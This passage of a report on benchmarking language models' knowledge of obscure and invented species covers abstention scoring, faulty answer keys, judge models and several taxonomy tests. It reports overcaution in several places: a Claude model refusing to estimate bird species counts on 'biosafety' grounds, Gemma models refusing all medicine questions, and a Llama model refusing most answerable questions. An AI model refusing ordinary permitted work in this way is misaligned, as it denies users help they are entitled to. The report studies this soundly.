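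Researchers can instead apply the threshold themselves. Moon made the models answer every question, asked them whether each answer was correct and used a set of marked answers to convert these replies into probabilities. 46% of the answers were above a threshold of 0.5, 17% above 0.75 and 4% above 0.9. But when Moon worked out the conversion on general trivia and applied it to questions about subjects of varying popularity, the score at 0.75 was again worse than never answering. For a species test, the marked answers should come from the same frequency bands and groups of organisms as the test.

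### False acceptance and false refusal

A score based only on invented names has the same weakness as a false acceptance rate reported alone. On the project page for their test of invented bacteria, Münch and colleagues describe a score from 0 to 3. A model earns 3 points for replying "NA" or refusing, 2 for claiming limited knowledge, 1 for intermediate and 0 for extensive, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect 3. The researchers also tested real bacteria, but the score doesn't include that result.

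Jung and Gonen found that models that often abstained on non-existent things also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones, which is a problem in practice.

Adding the false acceptance rate to the false refusal rate shows how well a model separates real species from invented ones. A model that abstains on 70% of questions at random will accept 30% of invented names and refuse 70% of answerable questions, so the two rates add up to 100%. The total is the same for any model that cannot tell real species from invented ones, however often it abstains. A model that accepts only 2% of invented names and refuses 20% of answerable questions does much better, with a total of 22%.

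Researchers should measure both rates with the same prompt, since an instruction that encourages abstention can change both. They should also report the false refusal rate for each frequency band. A cautious model may refuse few questions about mammals and nearly all questions about mites, so a single average would depend mostly on how many mites the researchers chose. The invented names have no frequency, so the best comparison for them is usually the band of real species with the fewest mentions.

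### Kinds of refusal

A program that counts both "I don't know this species" and "This species does not exist" as refusals will miss some errors, because the second reply is wrong for a real species.

A model or the service running it may also block a question for safety reasons. In *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, independent researcher DanRKAlex (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused to estimate how many species belonged to various groups of birds and cited a "biosafety" category. The refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer.

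Safety refusals could distort the results more in a test of bacteria, because some of the best-documented species cause dangerous diseases. If a filter blocks 40 of 400 questions about famous bacteria and the model answers the other 360 correctly, counting the blocked questions as abstentions gives a false refusal rate of 10%, although the model never admitted ignorance. Blocked questions about invented names make the model look better than it is, because they look like successful abstentions. For example, if the filter reacts to the genus name, a model could get credit for rejecting an invented species of *Brucella* without noticing that it was invented.

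| Reply | Real species | Invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct | Not possible |
| Specific but wrong answer | Error | False acceptance |
| "I don't know" | Abstention | Correct |
| "There is no such species" | Error | Correct |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Count separately | Count separately |
| Empty or cut-off reply | Count separately | Count separately |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* counts empty and cut-off replies as errors. That is reasonable for judging a finished product, but counting them separately from wrong answers is more informative for measuring knowledge.

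Some replies fall between these categories. Asked about the invented species *Qipengyuania quanzhouensis*, a model might write, "I don't know *Qipengyuania quanzhouensis*, but other members of the genus are often yellow." This is an abstention with a true statement about the genus, not a fabrication. A reply that *Q. quanzhouensis* is "probably yellow" is hedged but still treats the species as real. The researcher should decide how to mark such replies before seeing the results.

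### Scoring a range

The bird test used numerical ranges, which allow a model to express partial knowledge. In July 2026, DanRKAlex reported asking six OpenAI and Anthropic models how many species belonged to various genera, families and orders of birds. For each group, the model gave a low, middle and high estimate, to which it was supposed to assign a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, of being above the true number. DanRKAlex scored 54 estimates per model against version 15.2 of the IOC World Bird List.

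DanRKAlex scored the ranges with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between a forecast and the true number, so lower is better. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of the error. For a range, the score depends on how far the range is from the truth and how wide it is.

A simplified version uses only the three estimates. It multiplies each estimate's distance from the true number by the estimate's stated probability (0.1, 0.5 or 0.9) if the true number is higher than the estimate, or by 1 minus that probability if it is lower. The score is the sum of the three results.

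| Estimates | Penalty if the family has 26 species | Penalty if it has 50 species |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 25, 30 | 1.5 | 33.5 |
| 10, 25, 60 | 5.5 | 17.5 |

A narrow range scores better than a wide one when it contains the true number and much worse when it does not. A model gets the best expected score by stating its real uncertainty.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored best overall and on groups where experts dispute the classification, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored best on undisputed groups. These rankings are weak evidence, since DanRKAlex estimated that reliably telling the two models apart would take more than 3,000 questions.

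The test also revealed mistakes that could be identified without an answer key. A genus cannot have more species than the family it belongs to. DanRKAlex asked about each group in a separate session so that the models could not check their earlier answers. Only two sets of estimates broke this rule, both from Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku and the two GPT-4o models sometimes gave a genus and its family the same number of species. This can be correct if the family contains only one genus, but DanRKAlex confirmed from the models' written reasoning that they had confused the two levels.

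A common measure of calibration compares a model's average confidence with its accuracy. GPT-4o scored best on this measure because its confidence hardly varied and happened to match its accuracy. A model that reports 60% confidence for every species and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated by this measure, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

Ranges would also suit other numerical facts in taxonomic databases, such as the year a species was described. They are less useful for families or places of origin, which have no natural order.

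### What a faulty answer key does

Since no database is complete, some supposedly invented names may belong to real species. Let *π* be the share that do, *f* the model's acceptance rate for names that really are invented, and *a* its acceptance rate for the real ones. The measured acceptance rate will then be (1 − *π*)*f* + *πa*.

Suppose 5% of the supposedly invented names are real, and the model accepts 2% of the invented names and 80% of the real ones. The observed error rate is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.059, or 5.9%. This is almost three times the true rate of 2%, and in about two-thirds of the apparent errors the model correctly recognised a real species.

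| Share of "invented" names that are real | Observed rate if the model accepts 80% of real names | Observed rate if it accepts 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 2.9% |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic, because any real species the researcher overlooked is likely to be obscure. But the left-hand column shows that the error is largest for the models that know the most, and it can reverse a ranking. If 5% of the supposedly invented names are real, a model that accepts 4% of invented names and 20% of real ones would have an observed rate of 4.8%. It would appear more careful than the model with an observed rate of 5.9%, although it accepts invented names twice as often.

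Most of this error is easy to correct. In a test of 1,000 names with an observed rate of 5.9%, a researcher needs to look up only the 59 names that the model accepted. About 40 of them would be real. Removing those leaves 19 acceptances among 960 names, which is very close to the true 2%. A researcher who tests several models should remove each real name from all of their results.

Wrong entries for real species have the opposite effect, because they make correct answers look like errors. This matters more when the rule penalises errors, so a test with a high threshold needs a very accurate key. Suppose 5% of the key's entries are wrong for the famous species in the earlier example, on which the model is right 95% of the time. If the model's answers never match the wrong entries, its accuracy appears to be about 90%. Its score falls from 0.80 to 0.61 at *t* = 0.75, and from 0.50 to almost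 zero at *t* = 0.9.

### Can another model do the marking?

Researchers often use a second language model as a judge, especially for long answers. Judges accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones, and these errors don't usually cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers but also 30% of wrong ones. This judge overestimates a model's accuracy if the true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates it if the true accuracy is above 75%.

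In a species test, such a judge would understate the effect of obscurity. If the true accuracies in the three bands were 95%, 60% and 10%, its scores would give 87%, 66% and 36%. The gap between famous and obscure species would shrink from 85 percentage points to 51.

The correction for the judge's errors uses the same arithmetic as the correction for a faulty key. Let *s* be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *e* the share of wrong answers it accepts. The true accuracy is then (observed accuracy − *e*)/(*s* − *e*). For the obscure species this gives (0.36 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.1, which matches their true accuracy. People have to mark a sample of answers to estimate *s* and *e*. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples with these error rates, about 200 hand-marked answers were enough for a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points, provided that the test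 was very large.

Small errors in the estimates can still change the corrected accuracy a lot. If a researcher estimated that the judge above accepted 33% of wrong answers when it really accepted 30%, the corrected accuracy for obscure species would be about 5% instead of 10%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the problem grows as *s* and *e* get closer, and warns against using one set of estimates for several models if the judge treats their answers differently. Each frequency band also needs its own estimates, because the judge is itself a language model and may know less about obscure species.

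Answers about invented names are easier to judge, but small judging errors distort the result more when the true rate is low. If a judge misread 5% of abstentions and 5% of acceptances, roughly the error rate of the judge Bang and colleagues used, a true false acceptance rate of 2% would appear as 6.8%.

The judge also needs the right instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with human markers on 900 answers to general questions. When the prompt told the judges to look for anything the reference answer didn't support, they often marked true extra details as hallucinations. On one set of 300 answers, GPT-5.4 wrongly marked 144 as hallucinated. When the prompt told it to look for contradictions and false claims instead, it wrongly marked 40, but it missed 17 real hallucinations, up from none. Claude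 Opus 4.7's marking changed much less between prompts, so a judge's general ability does not show how it will interpret the instructions.

This mistake is likely because taxonomic entries are short. If the key contains only "Erythrobacteraceae" and the model adds that the bacterium lives in tidal mud, the judge should grade only the family. If the question asks for a full description, somebody has to check the extra details against other sources, and failing to find a detail doesn't prove that the model made it up. When Naboulsi used a program to look up citations in five databases, the program's verdicts matched human ones only 46% of the time, partly because it could not distinguish publications that did not exist from those the databases did not cover.

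A program can score a family, author or year by comparing the answer with a list of accepted names and spellings, so no judge is necessary. Simple programs are less reliable at recognising abstentions. Moon compared a program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence with a language model that read the whole reply, and both also checked whether answers were correct. On 60 replies where the two disagreed, the language model matched the human verdict 87% of the time and the program 10%. Many of the models being tested had abstained without saying so in the first sentence.

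## How well do models recall facts about rarely mentioned species?

In May 2026 the best language models answered nearly every textbook question about plant taxonomy correctly but missed between 10% and 37% of a much harder set of questions about plant genera. In tests of knowledge about animals, models' scores differed greatly between well-known and little-known groups on some kinds of question and only slightly on others. None of these studies counted how often each name occurs in text, so they give only indirect evidence about rarely mentioned species.

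### Hard questions about plants

He, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 closed-book questions in Chinese for *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Long-Tail Plant Taxonomic Knowledge with PTTB-600*. The 200 general questions cover naming rules, anatomical terms and evolutionary relationships, and the 300 specialised ones cover commonly taught families and genera. The other 100 are "long-tail" questions, which offer no answer options and typically require the model to name an uncommon genus from fine details of its flowers or fruit.

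The researchers tested 31 model configurations between 4 and 7 May 2026. They tested some models both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. All 31 configurations got at least 197 of the 200 general questions right, and 21 got all of them right. The six with the highest total scores got every general question right but did much worse on the long-tail questions.

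| Model | Specialised questions (of 300) | Long-tail questions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 297 | 90 |
| Grok 4-20 reasoning | 295 | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 294 | 69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (thinking) | 292 | 65 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview (thinking) | 291 | 65 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro (thinking) | 293 | 63 |

Gemini's overall lead is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the other five could easily change order with a different set of questions. With only 100 long-tail questions, a score of 65 has a margin of error of about nine points.

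The long-tail questions differ from the general ones in format as well as subject, because all the general questions are multiple choice. Format makes a large difference to scores. The published ranges imply that the lowest-scoring entry answered 299 of the 310 multiple-choice questions correctly (96%), but only 111 of the 290 that required it to supply a name (38%). Most of the multiple-choice questions were also easier, so format explains only part of this gap.

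The question format doesn't explain the top models' drop on the long-tail questions either. Of the specialised questions, 190 also required a name without offering options. Seed 2.0 Pro missed only seven specialised questions in total, so it got at least 183 of those 190 right (96%), compared with 63% of the long-tail questions.

He, Xiao and colleagues designed the questions to find the limits of what models know and did not measure how often each genus appears in text, so the errors were not necessarily due to rare names. One of the most frequently missed answers was *Laurus*, the genus of the bay laurel, whose leaves are a common kitchen herb. The question relied on the number of stamens and other flower parts, and 29 of the 31 entries got it wrong. They would presumably have done much better if asked which genus the bay laurel belongs to, because that fact is less obscure than the details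 of its flowers.

The questions also differ from most of those a taxonomic database can supply, because they describe an organism and ask for its name rather than giving the name and asking for a fact. A model that fails to name *Ostericum* from a description of its fruit might still place it in the right family when given the name.

### When every model misses the same question

All 31 entries missed the question about *Ostericum*, a genus in the carrot family. The question was based on two features of the fruit: persistent calyx teeth and thin ribs of nearly equal size. Models answered with other genera in the family, including *Oenanthe* and *Chaerophyllum*. They may all have lacked the knowledge, but when every model misses a question, the answer key is also worth checking for an error.

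The expected answer to this question came from an identification key in *Flora of China*. Identification keys work by elimination, so the features at the last step only need to separate the few genera that remain. If a question gives only those features, they may also fit a genus eliminated earlier or one that does not grow in China.

The question about *Mosla*, a genus in the mint family, shows how this could happen. Its key features were two stamens and narrow staminodes (sterile stamens). Thirty entries missed it, and a typical wrong answer was *Salvia*, the sages, which also have two fertile stamens. The shape of the staminodes may still rule out *Salvia*, but the mistake is reasonable.

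In the study by He, Xiao and colleagues, the first author drafted the questions and answers, and three coauthors with doctorates in plant taxonomy reviewed them independently. They revised or removed ambiguous questions and listed alternative answers where sources disagreed. But reviewers can more easily confirm that *Ostericum* fits a description than that no other genus does. Botanists who have not seen the answer key could check this by answering the most frequently missed questions. If the botanists also give several different answers, those questions should not count against the models.

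The scores also don't show how often a model made up an answer, because a correct answer earned one point and both a wrong name and "I don't know" earned nothing. That difference matters under a rule that penalises errors, such as one with a threshold of 0.75, where each wrong answer loses three points. If all of Gemini's ten long-tail misses were wrong names, it would average 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 on those questions. On the same assumption, Seed would average 0.63 − 0.37 × 3 = −0.48, below the zero it would get by abstaining every time. If all the misses were abstentions, the two models would average 0.90 and 0.63.

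### Do models "know" the classification of 21,955 species?

A much larger study used the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) assessments of extinction risk. Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, tested five models on 21,955 species that the IUCN had assessed in 2022 or 2023. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, all without web search. Uryu left out models that specialise in reasoning.

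The models averaged 94.9% on multiple-choice questions about classification, from kingdom down to family. They averaged 27.2% when asked for the species' conservation status, such as Endangered or Least Concern. Uryu interprets this as a gap between knowledge and reasoning, in which the models can retrieve taxonomic facts but cannot make the judgements that conservation requires.

The 94.9% score is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. It combines two versions of the test: models averaged 98.0% when the wrong options were random and 91.8% when they came from related groups. To reject a random option, a model may only need to know that the species is a frog and not a fern. Even in the harder version, the species name can hint at the answer, as *Gentiana* does for the family Gentianaceae.

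The models seem to know a lot about how large groups fit together, since many genus names give no hint of the classification and 91.8% is still a high score. But this is mostly knowledge of genera and families, which a model could have without knowing anything about the particular species. Uryu's prompt also told each model to write out the kingdom, phylum, class, order and family before choosing an option. Scoring those written classifications separately, and comparing them with guesses from the name, would test recall better.

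### Why conservation status was so hard

The five models averaged 27.2% on conservation status, five points below the 32.2% they would have scored by always giving the most common status, although Uryu writes that they "exceeded" this baseline. GPT-4.1 scored 42.8%, so the other four averaged only about 23%. That is roughly what they would have scored by guessing at random in proportion to how common each status is (22.8%).

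Abstentions may account for some of the low scores. The prompt instructed models to reply "null" if a species was not on the Red List or they could not determine its status. Every species in the test had a status, so "null" was always marked wrong. A model that could correctly classify only 25% of the species and replied "null" for the rest would have scored below the baseline.

The models did best on species listed as Data Deficient, meaning that experts lack the information to judge their extinction risk. They got 49.1% of these right, compared with 18.2% of Endangered species and 9.0% of Near Threatened ones. A model might choose Data Deficient because it has little information about a species, and it would often be right because species like that tend to be poorly documented.

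The test does not show that the models failed at reasoning, because Uryu gave them only the name of each species. The IUCN assigns a status by applying numerical criteria to data such as a population's size and how fast it is shrinking. Without that data, a model could still answer correctly by remembering the published status, but this is recall, just like remembering the family. To test reasoning, a researcher would have to supply the population data and see whether the model chose the right category.

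Uryu also suggests that the gap reflects "inherent architectural constraints, not just data limitations". The results for different animals point more towards data limitations. The models gave the correct status for 50.8% of mammals but only 33.5% of amphibians, and a fixed limit on reasoning should have affected both. This comparison is rough because there were only 193 mammals and the most common status may be easier to guess in one group than in another.

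Conservation status is harder to recall than family partly because the prompt listed nine categories, and the models often confused neighbouring ones, such as Endangered and Vulnerable. A species' name also gives few clues to its status, which can change whenever the IUCN reassesses the species. A model that learned about a frog from an older article may give an outdated status.

### Where species live and what threatens them

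The Red List also records the countries where each species lives. Uryu gave the models a list of about 195 countries and asked them to pick every one where a given species lives. On average, 23% of the countries they picked were correct, and they found about 20% of the countries where the species lives. Uryu's main score for this task is higher, at 45.6%, because it gives partial credit.

The figures for threats, such as pollution or farming, are hard to interpret because they conflict. Uryu reports that 90.3% of replies contained at least one correct threat, but that only 4.2% of the threats the models named were correct on average. The models had only 12 categories to choose from, so a reply with one correct threat is at least one-twelfth (8%) correct. If 90.3% of replies reached that level, the average would be at least 7.5%. The two figures must come from different ways of matching answers,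 and Uryu's appendix mentions both a strict method and a looser one based on meaning.

An earlier project, *Large language models possess some ecological knowledge, but how much?* (Dorm, Millard and colleagues, 2026), found similar weaknesses in two models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. According to the project's code page, *eco-llm*, the models did better than simple baselines but struggled to place species accurately on a map and to classify the threats to them. These are the questions that require knowledge of the species itself, and also the ones on which a database is most likely to be incomplete.

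### Birds, frogs and fungi

Uryu's results partly support the idea that models know most about the organisms people write about most, and so should do better on birds and mammals than on fungi. Classification scores were 95.6% for vertebrates, 95.1% for plants, 89.1% for invertebrates and 87.5% for fungi. The gap between vertebrates and fungi was much wider on distribution, where the scores were 53.5% and 16.7%.

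Among the vertebrates, however, amphibians had the highest classification score (97.1%) and birds the lowest (93.9%). Amphibians also scored higher than mammals on distribution (59.2% versus 51.0%). Uryu suggests that this is because many amphibians have small, well-defined ranges. The correct answer for a frog that lives only in Ecuador is one country, while the answer for a widespread mammal may require a list of forty. Classification may be easier for amphibians because they have far fewer families than birds do.

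An older dataset shows the opposite order. In *Distilling Named Entity Recognition Models for Endangered Species from Large Language Models*, Atuhurra, Dujohn and colleagues (2024) used the May 2023 version of GPT-4 to describe the habitat, food and breeding of 607 endangered species, about 150 from each of four groups. They told the model to say so if it had no information. People then checked the answers against Wikipedia, the Red List and other sources, which took between five minutes and several hours per species.

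GPT-4 gave an answer for 97% of the birds, 71% of the fishes, 56% of the amphibians and 49% of the arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives). Its answers were mostly right. For example, its statements about habitat were correct for 96% of the birds and 81% of the arthropods it described. The first column of figures below combines both results to show the share of all species in each group whose habitat GPT-4 described correctly.

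| Group | Habitat described correctly by GPT-4, 2023 | Classification chosen correctly by Uryu's five models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 93% | 93.9% |
| Fishes | 61% | 94.9% |
| Amphibians | 46% | 97.1% |
| Arthropods | 40% | 89.1% (all invertebrates) |

The columns cover different models and species, so the table can't show how much models improved between 2023 and 2025. It does show that the type of question can change which group appears best known. A model can place an obscure frog in the right family by recognising the genus, but describing the frog's habitat requires information about that species or a good guess based on its relatives.

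GPT-4 probably guessed some of its correct answers in this way. Its statements about what amphibians eat were right 88% of the time, but most adult amphibians eat insects and other small animals, so a guess would often be right. Atuhurra and colleagues did not compare the answers with a guessing baseline, so the figures may overstate what the model knew about individual species.

Every species in that dataset had a Wikipedia page, yet GPT-4 gave no information about half of the arthropods. One likely reason is that a page may not contain the relevant fact. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) checked 23,694 records of one species eating, parasitising or pollinating another against the first species' Wikipedia article. Even after excluding short articles, they found that the article named the other species for only 3.9% of the records. For another 7.1%, it mentioned only a broader group,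 such as the other species' genus.

The same researchers tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on multiple-choice questions about which diseases a drug treats or should not be used for. It answered 65.7% correctly when the reference texts on the drug named the disease and 32.0% when they named neither the disease nor its broader family. If the same pattern holds for species, this is another reason to count documents that contain the particular fact, not just those that name the species.

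Averages for large groups are a poor substitute for such counts because they can hide most of the variation within a group. The best models tested by Münch and colleagues averaged 74% to 77% on bacterial traits, and models scored close to the overall average on each of the three phyla with the most species in the test. But within one phylum, Actinomycetota, they averaged 92% on one order and 74% on another.

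### Do larger models recall more?

Larger models generally recall more facts about organisms. Among 15 models with published sizes, Münch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on bacterial traits and the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Accuracy correlated less strongly with release date, at 0.43. He, Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern on PTTB-600, with a rank correlation of 0.69 among nine models.

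Neither result isolates the effect of size, because larger models usually also differ in their training data and methods. There are also exceptions, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 542 out of 600 in thinking mode with 284 billion parameters, fairly few for a leading model. Price was an even less reliable guide to scores. GPT-5.5 cost nearly seven times as much per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro but answered only six more questions correctly.

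Model size often seemed to make no difference on TaxoGlimpse, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues built in 2024 and used to test 18 models, including GPT-4. On its harder yes-or-no questions about the classification in NCBI Taxonomy, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat both the 70-billion version and GPT-4, but it hardly ever answered "I don't know", which the questions allowed.

| Model | Yes-or-no questions right | "I don't know" | Right when it answered | Multiple-choice questions right |
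|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.3% | 13.2% | 75% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.1% | 23.1% | 72% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 1.1% | 70% | 44.9% |

The small model led because it answered almost every question on a test where random guesses are right half the time. On the multiple-choice questions, which the models rarely declined, the larger Llama scored 20 points higher. Abstention does not explain why Vicuna, another family of open models tested in TaxoGlimpse, got worse with size even on multiple choice. Its largest version scored no better than chance.

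On TaxoGlimpse's harder yes-or-no questions, most models did only slightly better than guessing at the middle levels of the classification, but their accuracy jumped when the question was whether a species belonged to a particular genus. Sun and colleagues attribute the jump to the species' scientific name, which includes the genus, so it does not show that the models knew more about individual species than about families and orders.

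Making a model larger may help it more with broad facts than with specific ones. *CLADE* and TaxoGlimpse use text, but *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 models on photographs of organisms. They named the phylum correctly 72.5% of the time, the family 38.2% and the species 12.3%. In the InternVL3 family, the model with 38 billion parameters was 18.7 percentage points more accurate than the one with 8 billion at naming the class, but only 6.5 points more accurate at naming the species. This is weak evidence about recall from text, because the models also had to recognise what was in the photographs. But it suggests that averaging accuracy over all levels of classification could exaggerate how quickly models are learning about species.

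### Does thinking help a model remember?

Thinking before answering raised scores in all 11 comparisons that He, Xiao and colleagues made between versions of the same model. The gains ranged from 20 more correct answers out of 600 for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 65 for Grok 4-20. Almost all the improvement was on questions that required a name, where scores rose by 6 to 22 percentage points. Scores on the choice questions rose by less than two points, partly because they were already close to perfect.

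Thinking helps with many of these questions because it gives a model more chances to use facts it already has. To identify an orchid from its column and pollen masses, for example, a model can list the likely genera, recall what it knows about each and rule out those that do not fit. More thinking will not help if the model never learned the relevant detail, as may have been the case with *Ostericum*.

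In 2024, Sun and colleagues found almost no benefit from adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. GPT-4's results barely changed, and the smallest Llama 2 model abstained more often. The models they tested were older and had not been trained to reason at length, as current thinking modes are. The questions were also simpler. Whether a genus belongs to a family is a single fact, and a model that does not remember it can do little to work it out.

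How much thinking helps on a species test will therefore probably depend on the question. It should help a model connect an old name with a new one, or guess where a species lives from the meaning of its Latin epithet. Such guesses would raise the score without showing more knowledge of the species, so the guessing baseline matters more when models can think. Researchers should report results with and without thinking.

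PTTB-600 can measure little further progress. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed only 13 of the 600 questions in May 2026, and some of those may have faulty answer keys or more than one defensible answer. A higher score from a model released later in the year might not show that it knows more about obscure plants. A test that grouped species by how often they are mentioned, and sampled from each group, would leave more room for improvement because it could include plants that only a handful of documents mention.

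## Do models admit that they do not know a species?

Language models often describe species that do not exist, but the best ones reject almost all invented names when the prompt gives them a way to decline. It is less clear how they behave with real species they barely know. Work on obscure artworks and research papers suggests that models may fabricate more about real but little-known things than about invented ones.

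### Invented animals, plants and bacteria

Bang and colleagues found false acceptance rates of 11% to 95% for mixed names, but these rates cover invented medicines as well as organisms. They tested each of the 13 models on 2,000 names each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. The table leaves out the medicines and gives the percentage of invented species that each model treated as real. The last column is the average of the other three.

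| Model | Animals | Plants | Bacteria | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 14% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 29% | 35% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 45% | 58% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 19% | 71% | 81% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45% | 90% | 85% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 74% | 84% | 75% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 62% | 76% | 94% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 77% | 88% | 78% |
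| GPT-4o | 68% | 82% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 78% | 76% | 90% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59% | 93% | 97% | 83% |
| Mistral Nemo | 74% | 96% | 98% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

All 13 models accepted more invented bacteria than invented animals. On average, they accepted 54% of invented animals, 71% of invented plants and 78% of invented bacteria. The reason is unclear. Bacteria have far fewer genera than animals, so a swapped name may be more likely to begin with a genus familiar to the model, such as *Bacillus*. An unknown bacterium is also easy to describe vaguely, since "a rod-shaped bacterium found in soil" fits many species.

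Leaving out the medicines changes some models' results considerably. The two Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so Bang and colleagues gave them a rate of 0% for that category. This lowers Gemma 2 27B's overall rate to 61%, although it accepted 81% of the invented species. Its refusals to discuss medicines were not admissions of ignorance, and neither was a Claude model's refusal to answer DanRKAlex's questions about birds.

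Models seem unusually prone to fabrication when asked about species names. Bang and colleagues also asked about invented businesses, events and products, and all 13 models accepted fewer of these than of the mixed species names. GPT-4o accepted 19% of them, compared with 81% of the invented species. Each mixed name combines a real genus with a real epithet, both of which the model may have seen many times. An invented bookshop in Hong Kong offers fewer clues, and a model may also have learned that it cannot know every shop.

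Some of the low rates in the table reflect a general tendency to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B has an unusually low rate for a small model, but it also refused 83% of the benchmark's answerable questions, which came from Wikipedia. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models show the same trade-off. The newer one, Llama 3.3, was apparently more likely to answer any question. It accepted 75% of the invented species, compared with 48% for Llama 3.1, and refused 20% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 52%.

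The rates also count every acceptance equally. Bang and colleagues note that the Claude models often expressed doubt even when describing a species that did not exist, as in the cautious sentence about the Mexican plant *Koponeniella brandegeei*. A reply that invents only a country of origin does less harm than one that also invents a flowering season, a pollinator and a use in folk medicine. Counting the specific claims in each reply would show this difference.

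### Are some of the invented species real?

Because Bang and colleagues searched only ITIS, some of their 6,000 invented species names may be current names or old synonyms of real species. They report no check against a larger list, so the number is unknown.

The chance that a randomly drawn epithet completes an already published name depends on how many species names the genus has and how common their epithets are. Suppose a genus has 100 published species names, and each of their epithets occurs in one out of every 10,000 species names overall. The chance is then about 100 in 10,000, or 1%. At that rate, 6,000 swaps would produce about 60 published names, and the search of ITIS would remove only those that ITIS contains.

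The chance is larger for big genera and for common epithets such as *flava*, and much smaller for an unusual epithet in a genus with five species. Bacteria are probably the riskiest of the three groups, because taxonomists have renamed so many of them.

Most models accepted most of the names, and this would hold even if a high share of the names were real. Suppose that 5% were real and that models accepted 80% of those. Correcting for these errors in the answer key would leave GPT-4o's rate at 81% and lower Llama 3.1 405B's from 12% to about 9%. The errors therefore matter when comparing careful models.

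Bang and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could generate a new batch of names and search for them in the Catalogue's extended release. A specialist would have to check the matches, since some would be misspellings in the Catalogue.

### Bacteria, with permission to answer "NA"

Münch and colleagues tested 57 models, released between 2023 and 2025, on their 200 invented bacteria. The models only had to rate the knowledge available on each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or answer "NA" if the species was not real or they found no information about it.

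Of the 11,399 replies, 7,526 (66%) were "NA" and 3,835 (33.6%) were one of the three knowledge labels. The other 38 were technical failures. Münch and colleagues call the knowledge labels hallucinations, but "false acceptances" is more accurate, because a reply of "limited" contains no invented fact about the bacterium. The 33.6% also depends on which models were tested, and would probably have been lower with fewer small models.

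Acceptance rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano accepted one of the 200 names (0.5%), gpt-5 accepted five (2.5%) and xAI's grok-4 accepted eight (4%). At the high end, Meta's llama-3.2-3b-instruct accepted 92%.

The results depend heavily on how the label "limited" is counted. On their project page, Münch and colleagues also report how often models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge of an invented bacterium, which was between 0% and 0.5% of the time for the leading models and about 65% for the weakest. The main prompt defined a species with "limited" knowledge as one that typically had fewer than ten scientific articles, no complete genome and little or no presence in culture collections. An invented bacterium fits that definition quite well. A model may therefore have chosen "limited" only because it had no information about the species, though the instruction to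 answer "NA" should have prevented this.

The prompts are also ambiguous about whose knowledge the model should rate. MicrobeLLM, the software that holds the team's prompts, describes the simplest one as a measure of how much scientific knowledge is available for a species. Asking whether scientists know much about *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* is different from asking whether the model does. A model could correctly answer "limited" because the name looks like that of a recently described bacterium, without knowing anything else about the species.

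### How permission changes the task

The simplest prompt had no "NA" option, and MicrobeLLM's notes for it list "NA" as a sign of a low-quality response. A model that followed the instructions therefore had to treat every invented bacterium as real, and one small Llama model did so for nearly all of them. This prompt tests whether a model follows the format at least as much as whether it takes the species to be real.

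Some models declined anyway. Münch and colleagues report that larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku misclassified only 1.5% of the names with the simplest prompt, so most of their replies must have departed from the requested format. With the most detailed prompt, they misclassified 0%. The article elsewhere names gpt-5-nano as the best model, at 0.5%, so the 0% and 0.5% figures presumably come from different runs.

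GPT-4o accepted 91% of the invented bacteria in the test by Bang and colleagues, whereas Münch and colleagues describe its tendency to hallucinate as moderate. Permission to answer "NA" is only one possible reason for the difference, because the two tests also used different names and counted different things as errors. Bang and colleagues derived all their invented names from real scientific names, while Münch and colleagues included "Amber Field", which is clearly not the name of a bacterium.

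Measuring the effect of permission alone would require asking the same model about the same names with and without it. Jung and Gonen made a similar comparison and found that asking what a thing meant led to about twice as many false acceptances as asking whether it existed.

Someone who builds a database can write "answer NA if unsure" into every prompt, so tests that give the model this permission show what to expect. Tests without it are more relevant to a member of the public who misreads a label in a botanical garden and asks about the plant.

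### The best models

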